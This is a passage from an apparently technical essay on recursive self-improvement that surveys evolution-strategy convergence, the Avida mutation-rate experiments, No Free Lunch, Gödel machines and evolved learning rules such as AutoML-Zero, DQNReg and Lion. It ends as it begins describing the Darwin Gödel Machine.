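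More generally, let *p*<sub>*k*</sub> be the chance of escape on try *k*. The chance of never escaping is the product of the terms (1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>), which stays above zero if the *p*<sub>*k*</sub> have a finite sum. Rudolph proved that this sum is finite when every failure shrinks the mutations by a constant factor. The result holds even when mutations follow the Cauchy distribution, which produces far more large jumps than a bell curve.

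Rudolph's proof covers Rechenberg's kind of rule but not Schwefel's inherited mutation sizes, though Rudolph expected similar problems in other self-adaptive searches. Glasmachers, in *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point*, later analysed when a search of this kind is sure to converge and when it may stop too early. "Global" in that title means from any starting point, and a critical point need not be the best solution, so the result does not contradict Rudolph's.

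Rudolph also suggested producing one extra offspring in each generation from a mutation distribution that never changes, which adds little computation. The self-adapting mutations make the search fast, while the fixed distribution, the only part of the mutation procedure that adaptation cannot alter, guarantees that the search eventually escapes.

Self-adaptation can also speed up evolutionary search. Dang and Lehre proved that on some discrete problems, an evolutionary algorithm can tune its own mutation rate and gain a speed advantage that grows with the size of the problem. An experiment with digital organisms shows why the benefit depends on the problem.

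### Why selection can favour too little mutation

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each run had 3,600 programs of 100 instructions and lasted about 15,000 generations. A program's speed doubled with each rewarded logic function it could perform, so useful mutations led to faster copying.

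The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 runs of each. The best was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let the rate evolve. Fitness doubled about 48 times from the ancestor's level in populations at the best fixed rate, about 15 times in those whose rate evolved from a high starting value of 10, and only about 4 times in those whose rate started at 0.001. In the populations that started high, the rate fell past the best value without settling there.

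At 4.6 mutations per genome, fewer than one offspring in 100 is an exact copy of its parent. Many of the mutations do harm in every generation, while the useful ones that would make up for it arrive later. Clune and colleagues showed this by having programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. In the earlier runs with fixed rates, the best long-term rate had taken the lead only after about 230 generations.

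Selection acts on how many offspring a candidate leaves now, so it favours a better ability to improve only if the improvements appear before the lineage dies out. This is a serious obstacle for self-improving search, which depends on compounding gains in the ability to improve.

The obstacle doesn't always arise, however. Clune and colleagues suspected it depended on the fitness landscape, a picture in which similar genomes lie close together and height represents fitness. They built a much simpler world with genomes of ten symbols, where they could add or remove a valley between two peaks. The mutation rate evolved to nearly the best value when the valley was absent or narrow. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell, eventually to a tiny fraction of the best.

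Crossing a wide valley takes several mutations at once, so the wait is long. To test whether this wait lets lower mutation rates take over, the researchers had programs with the best rate, 0.24, compete against programs with a quarter of that rate. When all the programs started on the lower peak, the better rate won 149 of 250 contests and lost 24, with 77 undecided. When one program with the better rate started on the far side of the valley, the better rate won 242 and lost none. The effect also compounds, since a lower mutation rate lengthens the wait for the next useful mutation, which gives still lower rates more time to take over.

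In Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, higher mutation rates could spread because large improvements were available soon enough. A changing environment can have a similar effect. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes a protein model by Earl and Deem in which selection came to favour larger genetic changes when the environment shifted faster or further. But when Clune and colleagues made the environment fluctuate in their complex world, mutation rates still evolved to be too low. They concluded that on hard problems a high fixed mutation rate will often outperform one that evolves.

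### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

A more general objection is that no search can be better than any other on every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a precise version in 1997, the No Free Lunch theorem. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and let *A* and *B* be any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice. Then, for every sequence of scores *d* and every number of tests *m*:

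Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *B*)

The sum runs over every possible fitness function *f*, and P is the probability that a method's first *m* tests produce the scores *d*. Both methods therefore do equally well on average if all fitness functions are equally likely.

For example, with three candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible fitness functions. Whichever candidate a search tests first, it finds a score of 1 under four of the eight functions. After two tests, it has found a 1 under six of them, however it chooses the second candidate, because the first score provides no information about the others. A search that rewrites itself is still a search, so the theorem applies to it too.

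The objection's weak point is its assumption that every fitness function counts equally. Nearly all possible functions assign unrelated scores to candidates, so finding one good candidate doesn't help to find another. In most real problems, however, similar candidates tend to have similar scores.

If the scores in the small case never fall from left to right, only four functions remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search that starts at the right finds a 1 on its first test in three of the four, while a search that starts at the left does so in only one. Toussaint (2003), in *The evolution of genetic representations and modular adaptation*, starts from a restricted set of problems to develop a theory of how evolution adapts the variation it produces.

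An evolving search can therefore get better at the problems it meets by learning to exploit their regularities, but the theorem implies that this improvement is specific to those problems. Once a search in the small case starts at the right, it has nothing more to learn about where to start. Further improvement has to come from regularities it does not yet exploit, and the theorem does not establish how many of those the real world contains.

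### Requiring a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids short-sighted selection by replacing the score with a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

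The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making the rewrite now has a higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is would let the machine keep searching and perhaps find something better, so the proof also shows that the rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls such rewrites globally optimal. Unlike Rudolph's search, the machine cannot get stuck by accepting a change that only looked good for the moment.

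The faulty learning rule (0.1, 0.45) from the first section passed a five-step test but would have failed a longer one. A short proof covers every step, since each step multiplies the weight by 1.35 and adds 0.2, so the weight never stops growing. But a proof can't correct errors in the definition of success. If the utility function counted only the fifth step, a Gödel machine could prove that the faulty rule was an improvement and would adopt it.

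Demanding proof also means that the machine must ignore some rewrites that would help, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine must also ignore rewrites whose proofs it cannot find with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber is not worried about the first limit, because he thinks that humans could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. This seems hasty, since people adopt medicines, engines and computer programs because they have tested them. Proving that a change to a large neural network will help it in the real world would also require axioms about the real world that nobody has.

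Evolutionary search can accept an improvement without an explanation of why it works. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) notes that the outcome of self-modifying code is generally unpredictable, and that evolution can produce better operators only because it measures fitness after the operators have run. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, also relies on tests instead of proofs.

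Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm falls between the two. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, it undoes self-modifications that do not, in the long run, increase the reward the learner collects per unit of time. It needs no proof and, unlike ordinary selection, evaluates a change by its later consequences. It is not guaranteed to find the best change, which Schmidhuber gives as his reason for designing the Gödel machine.

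### Yampolskiy's proposed limits

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects arguments that recursive self-improvement is limited or impossible. Some are much stronger than others, and several apply to machines that reason about their own code but not to evolutionary search.

Computers need matter and energy, and physics limits how much computation these can support, so no process can improve forever. This limit has little bearing on the near future, because it could lie far above anything people have built, and a process can escape human control long before reaching it.

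Individual tasks can also run out of room for improvement. For example, no program can play checkers better than a complete solution of the game. This limits a search with a narrow fitness function, like the one in the first section's example, but it matters less for a search scored on a wide and growing range of tasks.

Matthew Mahoney argues that self-improvement without outside input adds little information to a program. He measures information by algorithmic complexity, the length of a program's shortest description. If each program in a series writes the next without outside input, anyone can reconstruct the *n*th program from the first one and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so a million rounds of self-improvement add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

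The calculation is correct, but the amount of information in a program is a poor measure of how useful it is. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, yet finding that move takes an enormous amount of computation. A program that finds good moves quickly is far more useful than the rules, even if it contains hardly any more information by Mahoney's measure. An evolutionary search can also take in new information from the random numbers it uses and from any tests that involve the outside world.

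Yampolskiy also attempts a proof by contradiction. Suppose that a program cannot solve some problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The modification was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. This argument equates what a program can do now with what it can become able to do, so it would also prove that a child who can't read can never learn to.

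A system that has to understand itself faces other obstacles. A squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works, and a more intelligent system's brain may be even harder to understand. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent mathematical system from proving its own soundness, which makes it hard for a program to verify a successor that uses the same logic. In the procrastination paradox, a machine puts off an improvement forever because making it later always looks just as good. These problems matter for designs like the Gödel machine, but they do not stop evolution, which produced squirrel brains and later human brains without needing to understand how they work.

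Errors that do no immediate harm are a more serious problem for an evolutionary search. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations that build up over generations until the software fails or evaluates its own successors wrongly. Something similar happened to the bacteria that lost the ability to live on foods they never encountered. A programmer can keep backups of earlier versions, but they help only if somebody notices the damage and knows which version to restore.

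The proposed limits that are hardest to dismiss concern testing. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being intelligent. This rules out a perfect test but may still allow a useful one, and Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a purpose may escape this limit. But he adds that most changes improve some abilities and harm others. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. A system that tries to exceed its own abilities also needs a test harder than any it can already pass, which he considers an unsolved problem. Hugo de Garis raised the related difficulty that the top level of the system has no higher level to judge it, which is also the problem with the uppermost operators in Schmidhuber's stack.

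### How the gains add up

None of these arguments settles how fast a self-improving search would grow. A simple model of its growth is

d*I*/d*t* = *c*·*I*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *I* is the system's capability, *t* is time and *c* is a positive constant. The exponent *r* measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. The model has three cases:

- If *r* is below 1, capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With *r* = 0.5, for example, it eventually grows with the square of time.
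- If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and capability becomes infinite at a definite date. With a starting value *I*<sub>0</sub>, that date is *t* = *I*<sub>0</sub><sup>1−*r*</sup> / ((*r* − 1)*c*).

No real system becomes infinite, so in the third case the model must become inaccurate before the date. Each case in the table starts at a capability of 1 with *c* = 0.1.

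| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | model has failed |
| 50 | 12.3 | 148 | model has failed |

At time 5, the highest figure is only 28% above the lowest. With some measurement error, researchers could easily fail to distinguish the cases this early, even though one of them reaches infinity only five time units later. They have to estimate *r* from measurements of real systems because it cannot be derived mathematically.

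When improvement is counted in separate rounds, its total can also have a fixed ceiling, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of capability and each later round adds 0.8 times as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 without exceeding it. The system has gained 44.6 points after ten rounds and 49.4 after 20. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the last, the total grows without bound, reaching 260 points after ten rounds, 1,867 after 20 and nearly 455,000 after 50.

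The continuous model has no fixed ceiling like the one at 50, and even a low *r* allows slow growth forever. A factor of 1.2 corresponds roughly to *r* = 1 if every round takes the same time.

Yampolskiy gives an example of self-improvement that reaches a limit. A program that makes other programs faster can process its own source code. He supposes that it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. On these figures the total gain is about 24%, even though the program is improving the same code that makes the improvements.

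### What testing costs

Rounds don't have to take the same time, and in an evolutionary search most of the time goes into testing candidates. A rough formula for the speed of improvement is

improvement per day = tests per day × share of tests that find an improvement × size of each improvement

If a search runs 1,000 tests a day and 1% of them find a 0.1% improvement, the search becomes about 1% better each day. A better searcher raises the share of successful tests. But if candidates take longer to test as they become more capable, the number of tests per day falls, which can cancel the benefit.

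Whether the same process is explosive or sluggish depends on how long each test takes. If each gain is 1.2 times the last, the first round takes a day, and each later round takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, then 10 rounds take 113 days and 20 rounds take about 18 years. The gains still grow exponentially with the number of rounds, but total capability grows a little more slowly than the square root of the time elapsed.

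As gains shrink, they also take more runs to detect. If scores vary by chance from run to run, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. When each gain is 0.8 times the last, each round therefore needs about 1.56 times as many runs as the one before, and the eleventh needs about 87 times as many as the first.

Each added level multiplies the computing required again. Suppose scoring one operator fairly requires testing 100 of the programs it produces, and scoring one operator on operators requires scoring 100 of the operators it produces. If a program takes a second to test, scoring an operator takes 100 seconds and scoring an operator on operators takes nearly three hours. If each program has to train a neural network for an hour, scoring an operator takes about four days on a single machine, and scoring an operator on operators takes about 14 months. Using more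 machines shortens the wait but does not reduce the total amount of computing.

Edmonds limited the computation his second level needed by scoring operators on how much they changed the fitness of the programs they had just worked on. His operators added only about a third to the running time, but this score measures immediate gain, which is what selection wrongly favored in Avida. Measuring long-term gain takes far more computation. To find the best mutation rate for a single environment, Clune and colleagues needed 750 runs of about 15,000 generations each, or more than 11 million generations in total.

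## Experiments that evolve learning rules

Scoring a learning rule takes little computing if the networks it trains are tiny. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) evolved learning rules for neural networks with two to seven inputs, one output and a single layer of connections between them. Each network had to learn from examples which input patterns should switch the output on.

### Evolving the coefficients of a formula

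Chalmers let the change in a connection's weight depend on four numbers available at that connection: the activity *a* of its input, the output *o* that the network produced, the correct output *t*, and the current weight *w*. The learning rule adds up these four numbers and their six pairwise products, each with its own coefficient:

Δ*w* = *k*<sub>0</sub>(*k*<sub>1</sub>*w* + *k*<sub>2</sub>*a* + *k*<sub>3</sub>*o* + *k*<sub>4</sub>*t* + *k*<sub>5</sub>*wa* + *k*<sub>6</sub>*wo* + *k*<sub>7</sub>*wt* + *k*<sub>8</sub>*ao* + *k*<sub>9</sub>*at* + *k*<sub>10</sub>*ot*)

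The genome is a string of 35 bits. Five of them set the overall scale *k*<sub>0</sub>, and three bits for each of the other coefficients set it to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. This allows about 34 billion genomes. Some of them encode the delta rule, which engineers already used for networks of this kind. With *k*<sub>0</sub> = 4, *k*<sub>8</sub> = −2, *k*<sub>9</sub> = 2 and zeros elsewhere, the formula becomes

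Δ*w* = 8*a*(*t* − *o*)

A weight then changes only if its input is active and the output is wrong. When *b* is 0, the learning rule in the first section's example works the same way, with an input that is always 1.

Each run started with 40 random genomes. To score one, Chalmers used the learning rule it encoded to train networks with random starting weights on 20 tasks, usually for ten passes through the examples, and then measured their average error. A score of 100% meant perfect learning and 50% meant chance. Genomes reproduced in proportion to their scores, 80% of the population exchanged stretches of bits by crossover, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping. The best genome always survived. Over 1,000 generations, a run could try at most 40,000 different genomes, about one in every 860,000 possible.

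The first generation scored between 40% and 60%. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs averaged 92%, and the worst of them scored 79%. Two runs found the delta rule, though one of these had such a small *k*<sub>0</sub> that its networks learned too slowly and scored only 89.6%. Two other runs found close variants of the delta rule. One of them, Δ*w* = 8(*a* − 0.5)(*t* − *o*), had the highest score, 98.3%. Unlike the delta rule, it also adjusts weights whose inputs are off.

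The evolved rules worked almost as well on ten tasks not used in selection, averaging 91.9%. This result depended on the variety of tasks used to select the rules. When Chalmers selected rules on a single task, they scored about 90% on that task and 53% on new ones. When he used about ten tasks, the two scores were nearly equal.

The experiment shows that evolution can find a good learning rule when the genome can express one. Chalmers knew beforehand that the genome he designed could, and acknowledged that critics might accuse him of using this knowledge to constrain the search. He thought that evolving backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, would need either a very complex genome or a simple one rigged to allow it.

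### Evolving complete learning programs

Thirty years later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed much of this help. Each genome is a program with three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn. Setup fills a small memory with starting values. Predict reads an example and produces a prediction. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change the memory. The building blocks are 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices that people typically learn by high school. They do not include derivatives, so a program can learn by calculating how each weight affects the error only if that calculation has evolved.

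The main search begins with empty programs. In each cycle it removes the oldest program in the population, picks a few others at random, copies the best of these, and usually mutates the copy. There are three kinds of mutation:

- inserting an instruction or removing one
- replacing every instruction in one of the three functions with random ones
- changing one argument of an instruction, such as a constant or the memory address it reads

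Real and colleagues did not use crossover. They tried a preliminary version and found that it did not help, although Holland had considered crossover more important than mutation.

Useful programs are very rare in this search space. In one test, the researchers generated random programs to solve linear regression, one of the simplest problems in machine learning. Even when they limited the programs to the right length and the necessary operations, only about one in 10 million did better than the standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search. On problems with nonlinear data, random search found no solutions.

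The researchers generated data with a two-layer "teacher" network and used evolution to search for programs that could reproduce its outputs. With one teacher, the evolved program contained the teacher's weights as constants. With 100 different teachers, fixed weights no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned them by backpropagation. Its Learn function has eight instructions, which compute the error, pass it back through the network and update both layers. The program works even though its update for the second layer only approximates the correct one.

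This test still restricted the search to operations that such a network needs. In the main experiment, Real and colleagues allowed 58 operations in each of the Predict and Learn functions. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart in small images, such as those in the CIFAR-10 collection, after a random projection had reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. The fitness function was the median accuracy over up to ten tasks. The searches ran on 10,000 processor cores and generally took five days. Real and colleagues report testing at least 2,000 programs per second on each core, which would total roughly 9 trillion programs in five days, many of them duplicates.

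The successful programs accumulated improvements one at a time, and the best one combined several techniques that people had also invented. It adds noise to its input and multiplies pairs of input values together. It also rescales each gradient, the set of numbers used to update the weights, to a fixed length. It makes its final predictions with the sum of the weights from all training steps, which gives the same classifications as their average.

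In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The researchers then tested the best program on full-size images, including images from three other collections:

| Images (two classes at a time) | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
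| ImageNet (reduced in size) | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The comparison was fair in one important respect, in that the researchers spent as much computing on tuning the two baselines as on discovering and tuning the evolved program. But the baselines were simple, and AutoML-Zero could not express convolution, a technique that image-recognition systems had used for decades. It also had to discover each layer of a network separately.

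Other experiments started from the evolved two-layer network and changed the training conditions. With only 80 examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known way to keep a system from memorising a small dataset. None of the 30 comparison runs with 800 examples did so. When training lasted ten passes over the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it lasted 100 passes. With ten classes of image instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, which Real and colleagues cannot explain.

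An evolved program can also arrive at a good value by coincidence. It might set its learning rate to the square of an unrelated vector because that happens to work well on the tasks used for selection. On other tasks the vector has different values, and the learning rate is no longer suitable. The researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants, which took a lot of time.

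### Evolving what an agent tries to minimise

Chalmers had suggested that genetic search might be more useful for reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from rewards and the known methods were weaker. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) evolved the loss function for such systems. A loss function measures the system's errors as a single number, and training changes the system's weights to reduce it. The rest of the learning procedure stayed fixed.

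They worked with agents that estimate the value *Q* of each possible action, meaning the total reward they can expect after taking it. A standard method called DQN compares this estimate with a target *Y*, which is the reward the agent just received plus the estimated value of the best next action. DQN multiplies the next action's value by a discount *γ*, usually slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The difference is *δ* = *Q* − *Y*, and DQN's loss is *δ*².

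"Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" evolves the loss function used to train an agent, which it represents as a graph of up to 20 operations. In 95% of cases, the search creates a new candidate by mutating the best of 25 randomly chosen members of a population of 300. Otherwise it creates a random graph. The only mutation replaces one operation with a random one and gives it random inputs. Each candidate first has to train an agent to balance a pole on a cart, and candidates that fail are not tested further. Fitness is the agent's average reward over all of its training, so rules that learn quickly score better than rules that reach the same level late.

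A search used 300 processors for about 72 hours and evaluated around 20,000 candidates, or about one per processor-hour. That is millions of times slower than AutoML-Zero, because testing each candidate requires training an agent through hundreds of games.

The search started from random graphs and rediscovered DQN's loss when the researchers selected on two tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. When they selected on pole balancing alone, it found the same formula without the discount. Both versions reached the maximum score on the tasks used to select them, so the missing discount did not show in the scores.

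The more interesting results came from populations that already contained DQN's loss. In an experiment with five tasks, this starting point raised the final training performance by 40% over random graphs. Another search, with three tasks, found a loss that the researchers call DQNReg:

*L* = *δ*² + 0.1*Q*

The extra term penalises high estimates. For a fixed target *Y*, the loss is smallest when its derivative, 2(*Q* − *Y*) + 0.1, is zero, so each estimate settles at *Q* = *Y* − 0.05, slightly below its target. The target itself contains an estimate of the next action's value, so these shortfalls add up over a long game, to as much as 0.05 / (1 − *γ*), or 5 points if *γ* is 0.99. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's estimates do stay well below the true values. This helps because DQN tends to overestimate the value of some actions.

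DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version, double DQN, on nearly all the small tasks, including ones not used to select it. It solved some puzzles in which the other methods earned no reward. The researchers had selected the rule only on simple tasks without images, but it evidently also worked on Atari video games, where the agent sees images of the screen. It had the best score in all four games they list, with 65,516 points in Road Runner compared with 44,127 for double DQN. The evidence from Atari is weaker than the evidence from the small tasks, because there are only four games and the competing scores come from earlier papers.

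### Lion and the search for a better optimizer

An optimizer is the part of a learning rule that sets how far to move each weight once the gradient is known. People designed AdamW, the usual optimizer for large networks. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved an alternative called Lion. Google has used Lion in its system for predicting which search ads people will click.

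Lion keeps one running average of past gradients, called the momentum *m*. At each step it mixes this average with the current gradient *g* and uses only the sign of the result:

*c* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*m* + (1 − *β*<sub>1</sub>)*g*

*w* ← *w* − *η*(sign(*c*) + *λw*)

*m* ← *β*<sub>2</sub>*m* + (1 − *β*<sub>2</sub>)*g*

The learning rate *η* sets the step size, and *λ* pulls the weights towards zero. By default, *β*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and *β*<sub>2</sub> is 0.99. Apart from the pull towards zero, every weight moves by exactly *η*, regardless of the size of its gradient.

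Suppose *m* is 0.2 and the gradient suddenly changes to −1. Then *c* = 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08, which is positive, so Lion keeps moving the weight in the old direction. If the gradient stays at −1, the momentum shrinks a little at each step and Lion reverses direction on the ninth. A gradient of −3 would have reversed it immediately, because *c* would have been −0.12. AdamW also keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides by its square root, which requires more memory. For one image model, AdamW needed at least 16 of Google's TPU chips, while Lion needed eight.

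The genome was a short program built from 45 mathematical functions, and the population of 1,000 began as copies of AdamW. Mutations inserted or deleted a statement, or changed one of a statement's arguments. A program's fitness was the accuracy, or a similar measure, of a small model it had trained. Training took less than 20 minutes on one chip. A single search used 100 chips for three days and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but it only had to run about a tenth of them because the rest were equivalent to programs it had already scored. Repeated searches brought the total to about 3,000 chip-days.

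Evolution did better than random search or tuning. None of more than 2 million random programs was as good as AdamW. Evolution also scored better than a search that could change only AdamW's constants, even when that search had four times as much computing power.

The main difficulty was that the final tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger than the tests used during the search. As a search went on, its programs kept scoring higher on these small tests, but at some point they began to do worse on a task about 500 times larger. This happened early in half of 50 searches. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and kept only those that beat the baseline at each size.

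They also rewrote the program they selected. They removed an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a step that limited the size of the gradient, all without harm. The program also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way to compute its sign. It updated its running average *v* in two statements, roughly *m* = 0.1*g* + 0.9*v* and then *v* = 1.1*m* − 0.1*g*. Substituting the first into the second gives *v* = 0.01*g* + 0.99*v*, which is Lion's momentum rule. But the search's exact constants were 0.899 and 1.109, which make the coefficient of *v* about 0.997 instead of 0.99. This gives the average a memory of more than 300 steps instead of 100, so Lion's constants also partly reflect human choices.

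Lion's advantage varied a lot between tasks:

| Task and measure | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet accuracy | 75.48% | 77.44% |
| Same model, with randomly altered training images | 80.12% | 80.77% |
| ResNet-50, an older kind of image model, ImageNet accuracy | 76.34% | 76.45% |
| Image generation, FID score (lower is better) | 4.7 | 4.1 |

On two smaller collections of text, Lion trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. When Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 7.5 billion parameters on a much larger collection, the models trained with Lion and those trained with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW, predicted text equally well. Lion's models did slightly better on a set of language tasks, but the researchers consider text prediction arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the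 dataset is large and high-quality. They also expect Lion to have no advantage when a model learns from fewer than 64 examples at a time.

Later comparisons by other groups found less of an advantage for Lion. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) summarises two of them. In the first, from 2023, Lion and AdamW performed about equally well on two older kinds of language model, though AdamW was better on a few tasks. The second, from 2025, found little difference between Lion and Adam, on which AdamW is based, for language models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Which optimizer works best may also depend on how long training lasts. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that some optimizers beat AdamW for certain training durations, while others were consistently worse.

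The sign function also has a disadvantage. Suppose a weight should reach 2, is now at 1.9, and moves 0.3 with each step. Without momentum, the weight alternates between 2.2 and 1.9 until something reduces the step size. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the function's abrupt jump can cause convergence problems in some models, and describes a refined version of Lion that replaces the jump with a smooth curve.

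Like Lion, the optimizer evolved in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) uses the sign function, and the paper treats this as independent support for the idea. But people had used the sign function in optimizers before Lion, so neither search discovered a new principle. The newer optimizer's two running averages have coefficients of 0.855 and 0.936, so they mostly reflect the last 7 and 16 steps. Adam's usual coefficient of 0.999 averages over about 1,000 steps, twice the length of the 500-step training runs used in the search. The search may therefore have favored short averages because its runs were short, and the paper calls for longer ones.

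### Gradients and language models instead of random mutation

Gradient methods, like evolution, can find learning rules automatically. They calculate how a small change to the rule would affect the result of learning, then change the rule in the direction that helps. Oh and colleagues used gradients to find a rule for reinforcement learning, which they published in *Nature* in 2025.

In the first section's example with *b* = 0, the error after five steps is 2(1 − *a*)<sup>5</sup>, and its derivative with respect to *a* is −10(1 − *a*)<sup>4</sup>. At *a* = 0.1 the error is 1.18 and the derivative is about −6.6, so raising *a* slightly will reduce the error. A genetic algorithm has to test mutants of *a* to find this out. The extra testing hardly matters when the genome has two numbers, but when it has a million, random mutations rarely improve many of them at once, while the gradient gives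 a direction for each.

Gradients work only if small changes to the rule have small, calculable effects. Adding a line to a program has no derivative, but it is an easy mutation in AutoML-Zero. Gradient methods often produce rules that are neural networks, and Chen and colleagues note that earlier optimizers of this kind struggled on models much larger than those used to develop them. Programs and formulas are also easier to inspect than neural networks. Co-Reyes and colleagues, for example, could see from one extra term why DQNReg lowers its estimates.

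The success of gradients suggests that restricting genetic algorithms alone would not prevent this kind of self-modification, because an AI system might be able to improve its learning rule without any population, crossover or random mutation.

Language models could also replace random mutation, and AI research agents already write code in which a model could propose a new learning rule. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, agents write complete scripts for training other models, so they can replace the optimizer and the loss function. But that system selects agents for their overall research performance, so its results do not show whether a language model can find a learning rule that beats AdamW across many tasks. Testing this would require trying the rule on a series of much larger tasks that the search never used, as Chen and colleagues did with Lion, followed by comparisons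 by other groups.

### What people kept in their own hands

Each of these searches could change a learning rule but not the search itself. AutoML-Zero, the reinforcement-learning experiments and the search that found Lion all used essentially the same handwritten procedure, in which the best of a few randomly chosen candidates becomes a parent and the oldest candidate is removed. Real and colleagues mention earlier proposals for programs that improve themselves, including Schmidhuber's thesis, and say they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement".

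Finding a better learning rule did not make these searches faster. Lion may train an image model in less time than AdamW, but a search for Lion's successor has to test each candidate by training a model with that candidate's rule, so Lion's speed does not shorten the tests. Chen and colleagues restarted their search from the best program found so far, which gave it a better starting point, but the mutations were just as random as before.

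People also influenced what the searches could find by choosing the building blocks and the tasks. Chen and colleagues tried adding loops, conditions and new functions to the building blocks of the search that found Lion, then left them out because they brought no improvement. They acknowledge that the remaining functions favour optimizers similar to existing ones and cannot express some more advanced ones. The choice of tasks also mattered. Chalmers got general learning rules only when he used enough tasks, and the rule evolved by Co-Reyes and colleagues lost the discount when they used only one.

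If a language model proposed a better optimizer and its developers used it to train the next version, that version might be better at the search and propose an even better optimizer. The gain from each round would depend on how much a better optimizer improves a large language model. The comparisons of Lion with AdamW and Adam suggest that the improvement from Lion was close to zero.

The loop is shorter when the system evolves the code around a language model instead of the rule that trains it, because developers do not have to train a new model each round. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* put one of its evolved agents in charge of the search. The agent found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it searched better than the human-built agent, and more runs would have been too expensive.

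## Experiments in which programs rewrite their own code

In 2001, the computer scientist Lee Spector introduced autoconstructive evolution, in which programs build their own offspring, so the search needs no separate mutation procedure. Each program contains code for attempting the task and code for constructing its children, so the children also inherit a way of reproducing. This removes the need for Schmidhuber's stack of operators. The problem that Clune and colleagues found in Avida remains, because a program that makes safe, nearly identical children can still displace one whose children vary more.

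Promptbreeder, a system from 2023, evolves prompts for a language model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* notes in its survey of earlier work that some optimizers of this kind also evolve their mutation prompts, the instructions that tell the model how to change a prompt. Such an instruction has the same role as the number *s* in the first section, but it can determine the kind of change as well as its size. For example, "Make the prompt shorter" and "add a worked example" would produce different kinds of offspring.

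Later systems let a language model rewrite its entire agent scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that make it act as an agent. The model's weights stay the same. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an early example, Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running. Most of the systems that followed keep a population of agents and select among them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine step by step

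Editing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built on this assumption.

The first agent was deliberately simple. It had a language model, a tool for running commands, and an editing tool that could only display or overwrite whole files. The system then produced 80 new agents, each in the same way:

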